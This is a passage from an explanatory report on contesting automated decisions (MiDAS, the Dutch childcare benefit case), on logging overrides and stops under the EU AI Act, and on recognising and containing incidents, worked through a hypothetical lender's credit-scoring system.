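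In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of the procedure. MiDAS flagged a discrepancy, sometimes after spreading a person's income over a longer period, much as Robodebt did. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many claimants had stopped using their accounts when their benefits ended. If a claimant did not reply, the system could treat that as grounds for a fraud finding. The claimants said the agency did not tell them in the questionnaire what it suspected, so even those who saw it had little to respond to.

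Claimants had a right to appeal, but the time limit could expire before they knew of the decision. Many learned of it only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. An agency should not start the period for objecting until it has reason to believe that the notice arrived. If a message to an online account stays unopened, the agency can send a letter, and if the letter comes back, staff should try to call. A failure to reply may justify a decision about a missing form, but it is not evidence that the person intended to deceive.

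### The Netherlands: objections that the rules defeated

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit as an advance from the tax authority, which calculates the final amount later. The authority used a risk model to select applications for manual checks. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that the model's use of Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

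A parent could object to a decision about her benefit, but she generally did not know why the authority had picked her file. Even if she had known, the objection would have been decided on her contracts and payments. An official might find a real error in her paperwork while equally flawed files from Dutch nationals went unchecked, so each decision could look correct by itself. Finding this kind of discrimination requires comparing who gets checked across all applicants, which an individual parent cannot do.

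Recovery rules then made small errors ruinous. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, and the benefit covers €9,000 and the parent must pay the other €1,000. She has proof of paying only €900. A proportional rule would reduce the benefit to 90 percent of €9,900, so she would have to repay €90. Under the authority's all-or-nothing interpretation, she had to repay the full €9,000. The highest court for these disputes, a division of the Council of State, accepted that interpretation until October 2019. Until then, an official could hear an objection fairly and carefully and still reject it.

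Many parents did not get a careful hearing. In *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017), the National Ombudsman examined how the authority had treated 232 families after stopping their benefit. The authority had not told parents clearly what evidence was missing, and they waited a long time without the money for decisions on their objections. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) that ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had also failed.

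Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a parent could ask what role the risk model had played, and a truthful answer might reveal that the model used nationality. This right would not change the recovery rule, so officials who handle objections also need authority to depart from a rule that produces an absurd result, or at least a duty to report the rule to someone who can change it.

### Why few complaints prove little

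A low number of complaints is weak evidence that an organisation's decisions are right, although organisations often cite it. At the lender, a wrongly refused applicant complains only if she understands that she can, suspects a mistake, and has the time and documents to pursue it. If half of the 150 wrongly refused applicants understand the letter, two in five of those suspect a mistake, and half of those complain, the lender receives 15 justified complaints. That is 0.5 percent of its 3,000 refusals, while the true error rate is 5 percent.

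Suppose the lender then removes the reasons from its letters, and only one in ten of those who understand their rights suspects a mistake. Justified complaints fall from 15 to about four. A manager who tracks only the number of complaints would wrongly conclude that the system had improved.

The people with the most to lose from a decision may be the least able to contest it. Someone who has just lost her benefits may have to find work or move house before she can look for old payslips. Others pay what the government demands because they assume it is right. In Michigan, people who never saw the finding against them could not appeal it.

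The share of complaints that succeed is also a poor estimate of the error rate, as the appeals against UnitedHealth showed. The lender has to examine a random sample of uncontested refusals, because the result does not depend on whether applicants were brave or well informed enough to complain.

### From one reversal to similar cases

When a reviewer reverses a decision, she should record why. If the applicant brought new evidence about an unusual illness, the reversal may concern nobody else. But if an income record was wrong, the same data feed also supplied other files, so one confirmed error is reason enough to search for more without waiting for several people to complain.

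Each month the lender refuses about 300 applicants who have two or more employers, so six months of refusals come to about 1,800 files. Fully reassessing them would take 900 hours, more than five weeks' work for all six reviewers. The lender can save time by first recalculating each case with the declared income and having officers check only those in which the result changes. If the fault caused all 900 wrong refusals over that period and only one in ten of those applicants complained, the other 810 would get no remedy unless the lender checked the files.

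The law only partly supports reopening similar past decisions. The Platform Work Directive requires a company to prevent such decisions in future but does not expressly require it to reopen old ones. The GDPR's accuracy principle requires a company to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data. A lender that knows its data feed omitted salaries therefore probably has to correct the other applicants' records, even if nobody asks. It is less clear whether the lender must also reconsider their loan applications, but correcting an applicant's income while leaving the refusal in place would be hard to justify.

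A ruling that the method itself is unlawful should have consequences beyond the individual case. After the first Robodebt decisions, the government should either have appealed, to get an authoritative answer, or have stopped averaging incomes for everyone. The Royal Commission recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions. In a private company, the complaints team could send every reversal on these grounds to the head of legal, who would have a fixed time to contest it or change the practice. The manager responsible for the system's savings should not make that choice.

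The organisation should then contact the people it finds rather than wait for them to apply. Dutch parents had to register for compensation themselves by the end of 2023, so the state again relied on people to come forward after it had taught them to expect a refusal. The lender already has its applicants' addresses, so it can tell each one what went wrong and offer a new decision if a check shows that the applicant's circumstances have not changed.

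A new loan offer may not make up for the delay. If an applicant borrowed €5,000 elsewhere at 14 percent because the lender wrongly refused her at 8 percent, she pays about €300 more in the first year. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage from an infringement. The lender could use the same letter to ask each person whether she took out another loan, and pay the difference without making her sue. It also has to send the corrected income to any credit agency that received the wrong figure, because otherwise another bank may refuse her for the same reason.

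## Logging decisions, overrides and stops

The lender can write to the 810 wrongly refused applicants who never complained only if it has kept the data behind their refusals. It therefore needs a *log*, a record of events that the software writes as they happen and staff add to when they intervene.

With a good log, the lender can reconstruct any decision using the data and rules that applied at the time, and see what a person did about it and why. It can also search for every other case with the same fault, here every refusal where the applicant declared two employers and the data feed supplied one. The lender can do none of this if the system stores only the latest value of each item. Once the lender corrects the woman's income to €2,600, the software appears to have refused her against the lender's own policy, and her file no longer shows the feed fault.

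### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. It must be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and help the deployer monitor the system in use. Where relevant, the provider's instructions must describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

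The word "lifetime" refers to how long the system must be able to record events. Article 19 sets how long providers must keep the logs, and Article 26(6) does the same for deployers. Both must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. For credit scoring, all these duties start on 2 December 2027.

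Article 12 prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification. That log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

For other systems, including the lender's, the Act does not specify whether the log must contain the input data, the reviewer's decision or the reason for it. An override is probably an event relevant to monitoring the system in use, so a careful provider will record it. But Article 12 covers only what the AI system records automatically. If loan officers reverse refusals in the lender's own loan administration software, the credit system's log may show the refusal but not the reversal. Even a biometric log can comply without showing how long the two people looked at a match or whether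 one of them had doubts.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs if a fault is noticed late. If the missing salaries go unnoticed for a year, they cause 1,800 wrong refusals, and a lender that deletes its logs after six months can trace only the latest 900. While it investigates, it loses the logs of another five wrong refusals each day unless somebody suspends the deletion.

The retention period is longer in securities trading, where Article 25 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation requires investment firms to keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years. Manufacturers of medical devices must keep technical documentation for ten years after they place the last device on the market, or fifteen years for implants. Article 18 of the AI Act similarly requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. Neither documentation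 rule requires a log of each use to be kept that long, so an authority could still study a credit system's design years after the records of its decisions had been deleted.

The lender could keep records of refusals for three years everywhere, since Colorado already requires it to keep them that long. It should check this period against the time limits for legal claims in each country, and it needs a reason for keeping personal data any longer.

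### Two draft standards and a Spanish guide

Providers cannot yet gain a legal presumption that their logs meet Article 12 of the AI Act by following a standard. The first standard to give such a presumption under the Act covers quality management under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Two draft standards cover logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that by June the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The international text supplies the technical specification, and the European one relates it to the Act.

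CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, divides a log entry into parts such as a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. It gives a "user override event" as an example of an event and allows people to enter overrides by hand. Providers must justify which events they log and specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory. The safe choice for the lender is to have the system hold its refusals until it can record them again.

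CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, interprets the purpose of Article 12 more narrowly. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender's software would pass that test on the day it refused the woman with two jobs, because the right version was scoring a loan application, as intended, even though the data was bad. Other clauses of the draft do cover events that threaten fundamental rights. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to plan to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, even if that takes longer than six months.

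The logging standard, prEN 18229-1, is due to be published on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties for credit scoring begin. The Commission must then review the text before it can create a presumption of conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on AI standards that pass the comment stage and deal with any comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the logging standard is published this way, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

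Until then, the most practical text is AESIA's *Guia de registros* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency. *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* (Valín, 2026) summarises it in English. The guide lists fields that logs often contain, including the model version and its settings, the input data and their source, the output, and the user behind each action. Its sample record for a staff promotion system also includes the action people took after the evaluation and their justification, which Article 12 does not expressly require.

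### A record of one overridden refusal

The lender's record for the woman with two jobs could look like this. All the events take place on 10 November 2026.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | Unknown without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Decision 0417; application 88213; income data delivered on 9 November | Which events belong together? | Which other files used the same data delivery |
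| Input snapshot | Loan of €5,000; declared income €2,600 from two employers; recorded income €1,300 from one | What data did the system use? | Whether the data or the model caused the refusal |
| System and rule version | Model 4.2; credit policy of 1 October, minimum income €2,100 for this loan | Which rules applied? | Whether the refusal followed the policy of that day |
| Output | 09:12: refuse; score 540, cut-off 600; main factor income | What did the system decide? | What the officer changed |
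| Route to review | Declared and recorded incomes differ | Why did a person get this file? | Which selection rules find wrong refusals |
| Reviewer's screen | Layout 7: both incomes, two payslips; score and outcome hidden until first view | What could the officer know? | Whether the display misled the officer |
| Time open | 10:31 to 10:44; payslips open for six minutes | Was there time to examine the file? | Whether the lender allows enough time per file |
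| Action | 10:41, first view: grant; 10:44, final decision: grant | What did the officer do? | Whether the officer gave way to the score |
| Reason | Code 12, employer missing from recorded income; "Second payslip shows €1,300 from a bakery" | Why did the officer disagree? | Whether the case points to a wider fault |
| Authority | Officer 14, may reverse refusals of up to €20,000 alone | Did the officer have the power to do this? | Whether the override needed a second signature |
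| Effect | 10:45: refusal removed from the six o'clock batch; overnight rescoring blocked | Did the override take effect? | Whether it changed only the record |
| Notice to the applicant | 15:10: loan offer sent by email, text version 12, delivery confirmed | What did she learn, and when? | Whether she could act on the decision |

A log can easily omit what the reviewer saw, because the software displays the screen and then discards it. At Citigroup, an investigator with a record of the order and the click, but not of the misleading total on the screen, would probably have concluded that the trader had checked nothing. The lender can store the screen layout's number and a list of the documents and values shown instead of a screenshot of every file, provided that it can still reproduce old layouts.

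A logged version number is also useless if nobody can tell what "model 4.2" was. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends giving each training run and dataset a unique identifier so that engineers can reconstruct how a model was made. The software company should do this, and the lender should ask for a demonstration on one old version.

The lender must store the declared and recorded employers as separate, searchable fields so that it can find similar cases. Scanned application forms would contain the same facts, but someone would have to read 3,000 of them a month. Storage costs little by comparison, since a month's 10,000 decisions take up 200 megabytes at 20 kilobytes per record.

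### Why a name and a timestamp do not prove review

A record containing only "Officer 14, confirmed, 10:44" would not show whether the officer spent thirteen minutes on the payslips or clicked once without reading anything. If colleagues share a password, it would not even show that the officer was in the office. Uber lost its appeal case in Amsterdam because it had no better evidence than this about its reviewers.

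Timestamps are better at showing that an officer didn't review a decision than that they did. If an officer confirms 60 refusals between 16:30 and 17:00, they spent an average of 30 seconds on each, which is not enough time to open two payslips and compare them with the recorded income. A long interval is weaker evidence of review, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else.

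A reason that includes a fact the officer could have found only in the documents, such as the bakery in the sample record, is better evidence. Officers can still fall into pasting the same sentence into every file, so the lender should compare a few reasons with the documents each month. The record shows only how the officer handled one file, so the lender needs the planted cases to find out whether officers notice errors in general.

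### A record of a stop

A stop affects many people at once, so its record must identify the people it protected and those for whom it came too late. In this example, the supervisor stops automatic refusals two days after the override.

| Field | Entry | Unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 12 November, 14:05: fourteenth override in seven days with a missing second salary | How long the warning waited for a decision |
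| Decision and authority | 14:40: system supervisor, entitled to stop refusals alone | Who decided, and whether they had the power |
| Reason | Income feed may omit second employers; cause not confirmed | Whether the stop was sensible on the facts then available |
| Scope | All automatic refusals; approvals continue | Which decisions the stop covered |
| Effect | 14:43: 64 refusals held; of 100 letters already at the printing company, 70 recalled and 30 posted | Who still received a refusal |
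| Fallback | From 15:00: six officers assess files using payslips | Who made decisions during the stop, and on what data |
| Notices | Software company at 14:55; waiting applicants on 13 November | Who could have acted, and when |
| Restart | 18 November, 09:00: supervisor and head of risk; repaired feed tested on 200 old refusals; 312 files waiting | Whether anyone checked the repair first |

The supervisor took 35 minutes to decide, and the system then took three minutes to halt. The lender can use the 30 posted letters to identify people to contact.

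The supervisor should record the reason for a stop before anyone knows what caused the problem. In an account written a week later, the fault will look obvious, and a stop that turned out to be unnecessary will look rash. The record should also include failed attempts to stop the system, because they may reveal a defect in the stop control. The lender should store the record outside the credit system so that logging continues when the system is stopped.

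### Coded reasons or free text

Codes are easy to count. When 14 overrides in a week carry the code for a missing employer, the supervisor can see the pattern on a chart. If the officers had instead written "second job not there", "income wrong" and "see payslips", somebody would have to read all the notes or use software to sort them.

But a list of codes contains only the faults its author thought of. Officers will file a new fault under "other" or, if hurried, under the first code on the list. A code that is too broad also hides faults. If "income" covers both a missing employer and a recent pay rise, the feed fault is hard to find among ordinary cases.

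The lender can ask for one code and one sentence, which fits into the minute per file it has already set aside for reasons. Each month someone should read the sentences under "other" and add a code for any recurring problem. Officers should also know that an applicant may obtain these notes by requesting her personal data, which is a good reason to record what the payslip shows and leave out guesses about her health or character.

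### Later changes and personal data

After a complaint, a manager may be tempted to rewrite the officer's recorded reason to make it sound better. The lender can prevent this by not letting anyone change an entry. Staff correct a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one, and both remain visible.

Software can also make secret changes to the log detectable. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the lender should send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day. This method can reveal changes made after an entry was written, but not whether the entry was false to begin with.

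A log that nobody can change is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete personal data when the lender no longer needs them. One solution is to keep the applicant's data in a separate store and only the hashes in the permanent chain, so that the lender can delete the data without breaking the chain. The lender should add a random value to each entry before calculating the hash and delete that value along with the data. Otherwise, someone could guess a name and income and test whether they produce the same hash. AESIA's guide recommends that someone authorise and document every deletion, and that organisations keep records involved in legal proceedings until they have permission to destroy them.

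The GDPR also limits what goes into the log. The snapshot should contain the fields the system used and the documents the officer opened, not the applicant's whole bank history. For payslips, the log can point to the copy in the loan file, but only if the lender keeps that copy for as long as the log.

### When the software company holds the logs

If the software company hosts the credit system, most automatic logs are on its servers. Articles 19 and 26(6) apply only to logs under the organisation's control, so the lender may have little to keep under the AI Act. The lender still has to answer the woman's complaint, and it remains responsible for her data under the GDPR.

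The software company then has a record of the input, version and score, while the lender has a record of what the officer saw and did. They can match these records only if both logs use the same decision number and their clocks are synchronized. The lender's contract should therefore require a daily copy of the software company's logs in a readable format, notice of every version change, and a full copy when the contract ends. An authority can request the provider's logs under Article 21, but an ordinary customer has no such power.

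A third company may also be involved if the software is built on another firm's general-purpose AI model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) argue that the provider of such recruitment software may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, which makes oversight harder for the employer. If the credit system relied on such a model, its log should include the model version that the developer reports for each request. Otherwise refusals could change suddenly and neither the lender nor the software company would know why.

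Access to logs also needs limits. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 allows third parties to see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. AESIA suggests recording who opened a log, with what level of permission, from where and when.

### Logs as surveillance of reviewers

The sample record shows how long officer 14 had each payslip open. A manager could easily use these times to rank officers by speed, and officers would then close files sooner. The ranking would therefore cause the nominal review that the lender collected the times to detect. Officers who fear the ranking might also leave files open while they do something else, which would make the times worthless as evidence.

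The lender should still be able to trace each action to an officer. In AESIA's promotion example, the employer records which user took each action, partly to detect discrimination early. Without such a record, the lender could not notice that one officer reverses refusals mostly for applicants of one nationality. The lender can replace names with codes in routine reports and give managers figures for the whole team. Someone outside the lending department should hold the key that links codes to names and use it only for defined purposes, such as investigating a complaint or a suspected pattern of discrimination. Officers should be able to see their own records and find out who else has looked at them.

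The lender does not need keystrokes, webcam images or the length of an officer's breaks, since none of them helps explain a loan decision. If it bought AI software to rate its officers from the logs, that software would probably be high-risk too, because Annex III of the AI Act covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour.

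## Recognising and containing an incident

If the lender's officers reverse 23 refusals in a single day, someone has to decide whether this is chance, a fault the lender can handle internally, or an incident that an authority has to know about. The AI Act defines only the last. The lender needs its own broader scale, because a fault is easiest to contain before it causes the kind of harm the Act describes.

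### The four harms in Article 3(49)

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is a *serious incident* if it results in at least one of four harms, whether "directly or indirectly". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets them as follows:

| Harm | The Commission's interpretation |
|---|---|
| (a) Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Includes hospitalisation, temporary impairment of a body function, and psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities |
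| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious if it might threaten lives, for example; irreversible if, say, nobody can restore essential records or repairs would take years |
| (c) Infringement of EU law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights | Only if it significantly interferes with rights in the EU Charter "on a large scale" |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that can no longer serve its purpose; contamination or disruption of ecosystems |

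The Act required this guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published the draft only on 26 September. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but there was still no sign of one in early December. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists guidelines from May to July 2026 on risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on incidents. The draft is not binding, but it is the best indication of how the Commission reads the definition.

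A wrongful loan refusal rarely fits (a), (b) or (d). The draft treats harm to property mainly as damage to a thing that its owner can no longer use, so €300 of extra interest would hardly count, and even Knight Capital's loss of $460 million would be hard to include. Stopping someone's benefits could fall under (a) if it led to serious depression. But for most decisions about people, whether an incident qualifies depends on (c).

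The Act does not define "incident", and the Commission does not strictly distinguish incidents from malfunctions. It describes a malfunction as a system failing to perform as intended or to the level specified in its technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. An unplanned outage at a benefits agency could therefore be a serious incident if a missed payment made someone seriously ill, even if the software had made no wrong decision.

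### Breaches that show only across many decisions

The word "serious" appears in (a), (b) and (d) but not in (c), so (c) arguably covers any infringement, and a court could take it literally. In its draft, the Commission reads (c) narrowly because authorities would otherwise receive a stream of reports that require no action. That is sensible administration, but a provider that relies on the draft to ignore small infringements is taking some risk.

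The draft gives no number for "large scale". In its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the Commission asked respondents for examples of infringements that would and would not count as large scale, which suggests that it had not yet set the threshold.

One of the draft's examples is a model that uses applicants' postcodes and systematically rejects people from mostly minority neighbourhoods. Suppose 500 of the lender's monthly applicants live in such an area and the system refuses 225 of them (45 percent), compared with 30 percent elsewhere. At the 30 percent rate it would refuse 150 on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 10. The 75 additional refusals amount to more than seven standard deviations, so chance can't explain them. But a loan officer who opens any of the 225 files sees a low score with plausible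 reasons, and nobody can tell which 75 are the additional ones.

The lender still has to compare applicants with similar incomes and debts before it attributes the difference to postcode. If the difference remains, the lender has found an infringement that no review of individual cases could have found. The time limit for reporting starts when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, so it may never start for a company that never makes the comparison. The law addresses this mainly through the duty to monitor.

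### Caught, approved, or caused by several systems

If a loan officer reverses the refusal of the woman with two jobs before the letter goes out, the applicant suffers none of the four harms. The error is a *near miss*, which the Act does not require anyone to report. The OECD, whose definitions the Commission tries to follow, would call it an AI hazard, an event that could have caused harm but did not. However, correcting a decision does not always prevent harm (c). If recruitment software discards every female applicant and a recruiter puts them all back, the employer may still have infringed its obligations by using the software.

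If the officer instead confirms the wrong refusal, the system has still caused it. The Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction, and gives a loan denied because of a wrong credit score as an example of indirect causation. But under the draft nobody would have to report a single refusal, because it is not an infringement on a large scale. If a doctor relies on a wrong image analysis and seriously injures one patient, that would be reportable, because (a) requires only one victim.

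The draft excludes incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider would have a weak argument that this exclusion applies because the officer should have noticed the missing salary. Article 14 requires providers to design for automation bias, so an officer who trusts the score is making an expected error. The provider's argument would be stronger if the lender's staff had used the credit score to choose tenants for a block of flats.

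The test is harder to apply when several systems contribute to the harm. Suppose a payroll service changes its date format, and the credit system then reads every applicant's job as having started this month. Both products work as documented, but their combination leads to refusals for people who have held the same job for years. The draft can cover this case, because the harm would not have occurred without the credit system's misreading, and "unexpected system behaviour" is among its examples of an incident. It works less well if the lender refuses anyone with a low score from either of two credit agencies, and both agencies' software misreads the same court record. Either error alone would have led to the refusal, so removing just one would not have prevented it. Neither error therefore passes the causation test when considered separately, even though the two together caused the refusal.

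### The objection that the draft assumes one system and one event

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidance is written for incidents in which a single system fails on a single occasion. They give the example of pricing algorithms in the German fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed up prices without explicit coordination. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and share prices collapsed within minutes. They want the guidance to recognise harm that arises from interactions between systems or builds up over many events. They also object that the guidance offers no channel for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report incidents.

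The case of the two credit agencies supports the objection about multiple systems. The draft quotes the OECD's definition, which covers "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events", only in a footnote. The objection is less convincing about single events, because a large-scale infringement will usually consist of many decisions. New guidance also wouldn't help with the fuel prices or the Flash Crash, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes neither fuel pricing nor share trading.

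The lender should treat everything that contributes to a refusal as one process. If two products together harm applicants, the lender should inform both suppliers without waiting for them to agree on who was at fault.

### A severity scale that includes near misses

The legal definition is a poor guide to what staff should do at four in the afternoon. They need to know who is in charge and what that person may do without permission. The lender could use four levels:

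| Level | What has happened | Example | Owner | What the owner may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near miss | Someone caught a wrong output before it took effect | An officer reverses a refusal before the letter goes out | Loan officer | Reverse the decision and record the reason |
| 2. Single harm | A wrong decision reached one person, with no known wider cause | An applicant wins a review of her refusal | Head of complaints | Correct the decision, pay compensation up to a set amount, order a search for similar cases |
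| 3. Suspected pattern | Several cases share a cause, or a count exceeds its limit, even if officers caught every case | 23 reversals in one day | System supervisor | Stop automatic refusals, suspend the deletion of logs, call the software company |
| 4. Possible serious incident | One of the four legal harms is possible, or a fault has reached many people | Hundreds of refusals because of the currency of a salary | Head of risk | Keep the system stopped, bring in lawyers and extra staff, inform the provider and authorities |

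Near misses belong on the scale because they suggest that other errors went unnoticed. If officers catch 40 percent of wrong refusals, they miss three for every two they catch. Five near misses with the same unusual cause in a week therefore suggest that seven or eight other applicants received a wrong refusal. The lender should move such a group to level 3, even though each case alone is at level 1. A scale based only on confirmed harm would leave the group at level 1 until somebody complained.

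Anyone should be able to raise an incident's severity level, but only the owner of the current level should be able to lower it, and only with a written reason. Each owner needs a deputy. The manager responsible for loan volumes should not own any level, because stopping the system makes that manager's targets harder to meet. A lender that already ranks its IT failures should extend that scale rather than start a second one. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) similarly recommends a single framework in which words such as "serious" and "critical" mean the same thing throughout.

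### Duties to monitor, correct and suspend

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, so the Act is broader here than in its definition of a serious incident. The Commission's template for the plan will be voluntary, because the European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to impose one so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their own organisation.

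A guide to such plans from AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, recommends continuous indicators with automated alerts, plus periodic tests of performance and accuracy, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*. Alerts are better suited to detecting sudden changes, such as a faulty update, and periodic tests to detecting slow ones.

The software company could still miss a fault that its customers can see, because its servers record the refusals but the reversals may be recorded only in the lender's software. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but it doesn't specify which figures to send. The contract should therefore require the lender to send daily counts of reversals and the reasons for them.

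Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Accuracy far below what the provider declared is strong evidence of non-compliance, but an occasional wrong refusal does not prove it, because no credit system is perfect.

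Under Article 26(5), the lender, as deployer, must suspend use and inform others when it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk as the Act defines it, even without proof that anyone has been harmed. The Act takes its concept of risk from product safety law, where the test is whether the danger exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so a low, known error rate does not require suspension. After a serious incident, the lender must inform the provider, the importer or distributor, and the authorities.

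The article requires the deployer to suspend use of "that system", not just the faulty part. A lender that stops only refusals should write down why the remaining functions are safe. A full stop would exhaust its fallback in less than two days, which is a good reason for a narrower stop, but only if the fault can't affect approvals.

For credit scoring, Articles 20 and 26 both start to apply in December 2027, while the starting dates of Articles 72 and 73 are equally uncertain. The lender has good reason to monitor its system now, regardless of these dates.

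### An update that reads Swiss francs as zero

Suppose the lender is in the euro area near the Swiss border and many applicants are paid in Swiss francs. One morning the software company installs an update that makes the credit system read any income in a foreign currency as zero. Over the next nine working days, the system wrongly refuses 400 people because of the update, about 44 a day, in addition to its usual errors.

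The six officers normally reverse 117 refusals a month, or 5.3 a day over 22 working days. If they catch 40 percent of the new errors, they reverse another 18 a day, for a total of about 23.

To tell whether 23 is unusual, the lender needs to know how much the count normally varies. If reversals occur independently, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, here √5.3, or 2.3. A limit of three standard deviations above the average is 5.3 + 3 × 2.3, or about 12. Without a fault, the count would exceed 12 about once in 300 working days, giving a false alarm roughly every 14 months. The chance that this limit would miss the fault on its first day, because the count stayed at or below 12, is less than 1 percent.

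Real counts may vary more than this, for example because officers work through a backlog on Mondays, so the lender should check the standard deviation against its own records. The calculation also assumes that officers read all 181 refusals the system now produces each day. If they read their usual 136 and hold the rest, they reverse about 17, which is still above the limit.

A lender with fewer reviewers would notice the fault later. An officer who reads 500 random refusals a month normally reverses about 0.9 a day, and the corresponding limit is 3.7. The fault raises the average to only about 2.9, so the count would exceed the limit on roughly one day in three. Such a lender should also count reversals by reason, because even two cases of "recorded income is zero" are suspicious if there are normally none.

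#### How the fault stays hidden

If nobody counts reversals daily, an officer whose reversals rise from about one a day to four may put it down to a bad week. The officers correct each case properly and move on. Technical monitoring shows nothing wrong, because the system is running at normal speed and zero is a valid number.

A supervisor who checks the refusal rate daily should notice it rise from 30 to almost 40 percent during those nine days. A change in who applies could also cause that rise, whereas a rise in reversals means that people who examined the evidence disagreed with the system. If the fault ends on the ninth day, a supervisor who sees only a monthly report will see a rate of 34 percent. Complaints also arrive late, because applicants must first receive the letter and suspect a mistake.

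In this version, the lender learns of the fault on the ninth day, when a Swiss employer calls to ask why the bank has refused several of its staff.

| | Nobody counts reversals | Daily limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Lender notices the fault | Ninth working day | First working day |
| Wrong refusals caused by the fault | 400 | 44 |
| Reversed by officers | 160 | 18 |
| Missed by officers | 240 | 26 |

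If the supervisor checks the count before the six o'clock batch goes out, the lender can still hold that day's refusals, and none of the 26 applicants receives a letter.

#### Stopping it and keeping the evidence

Suppose the lender did not count, so the fault has run for nine days. The supervisor stops all automatic refusals before knowing the cause. The officers' notes then suggest that the fault affects applicants with foreign-currency income, so the supervisor can narrow the stop to them. About 63 such applicants arrive each working day, and the six officers together can fully assess 65 files a day. That leaves almost no time to review other refusals, so the lender has to borrow staff or hold those other refusals.

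The supervisor also has to find out what else the update reads as zero. If it reads debts in francs as zero, some applicants look richer than they are and the system approves loans it should refuse. The lender should hold approvals for people with franc mortgages too, until someone has checked a few recent approvals in that group.

Reinstalling the previous version would be the obvious repair, but it could destroy evidence. Article 73(6) forbids a provider investigating a serious incident to alter the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. The European Commission would count software updates and configuration changes to the components involved as such alterations, along with changes to log files and the disabling of monitoring tools. The software company should therefore copy the faulty version, its settings and the relevant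 data, and confirm that the copy still turns a salary in francs into zero. It can then inform the authorities and make the repair. This delay is tolerable because the system has been stopped and refuses nobody in the meantime.

The lender should suspend deletion of its own logs and save the income data in the form it was received. It also needs the software company's logs for the period and a record of when the update went live, so that it can tell where the list of affected applicants should begin.

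#### Who is on the list

A search for refusals with a recorded income of zero would miss a couple in which one partner earns euros and the other earns francs, because their recorded income is too low but not zero. The lender should instead search all refusals since the update for applicants who declared any income in a foreign currency.

Suppose this finds 570 refusals. The lender recalculates them with the correct income and finds that it would still have refused 170 under its policy, so 400 were wrong. Officers had already reversed 160 of these, which leaves 240 people to contact. The 160 stay on the list because the lender still has to correct their recorded income and check whether it passed the wrong figure to a credit agency.

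The head of risk now has to decide whether this is a serious incident. The system clearly caused the refusals, and the only harm that fits is (c). The GDPR's accuracy principle protects the fundamental right to data protection, and the lender recorded no income for people who had a salary. The refusals may also be indirect discrimination if most of these applicants belong to one ethnic group, which the lender would have to check. It is uncertain under the draft whether 240 people are enough for "a large scale".

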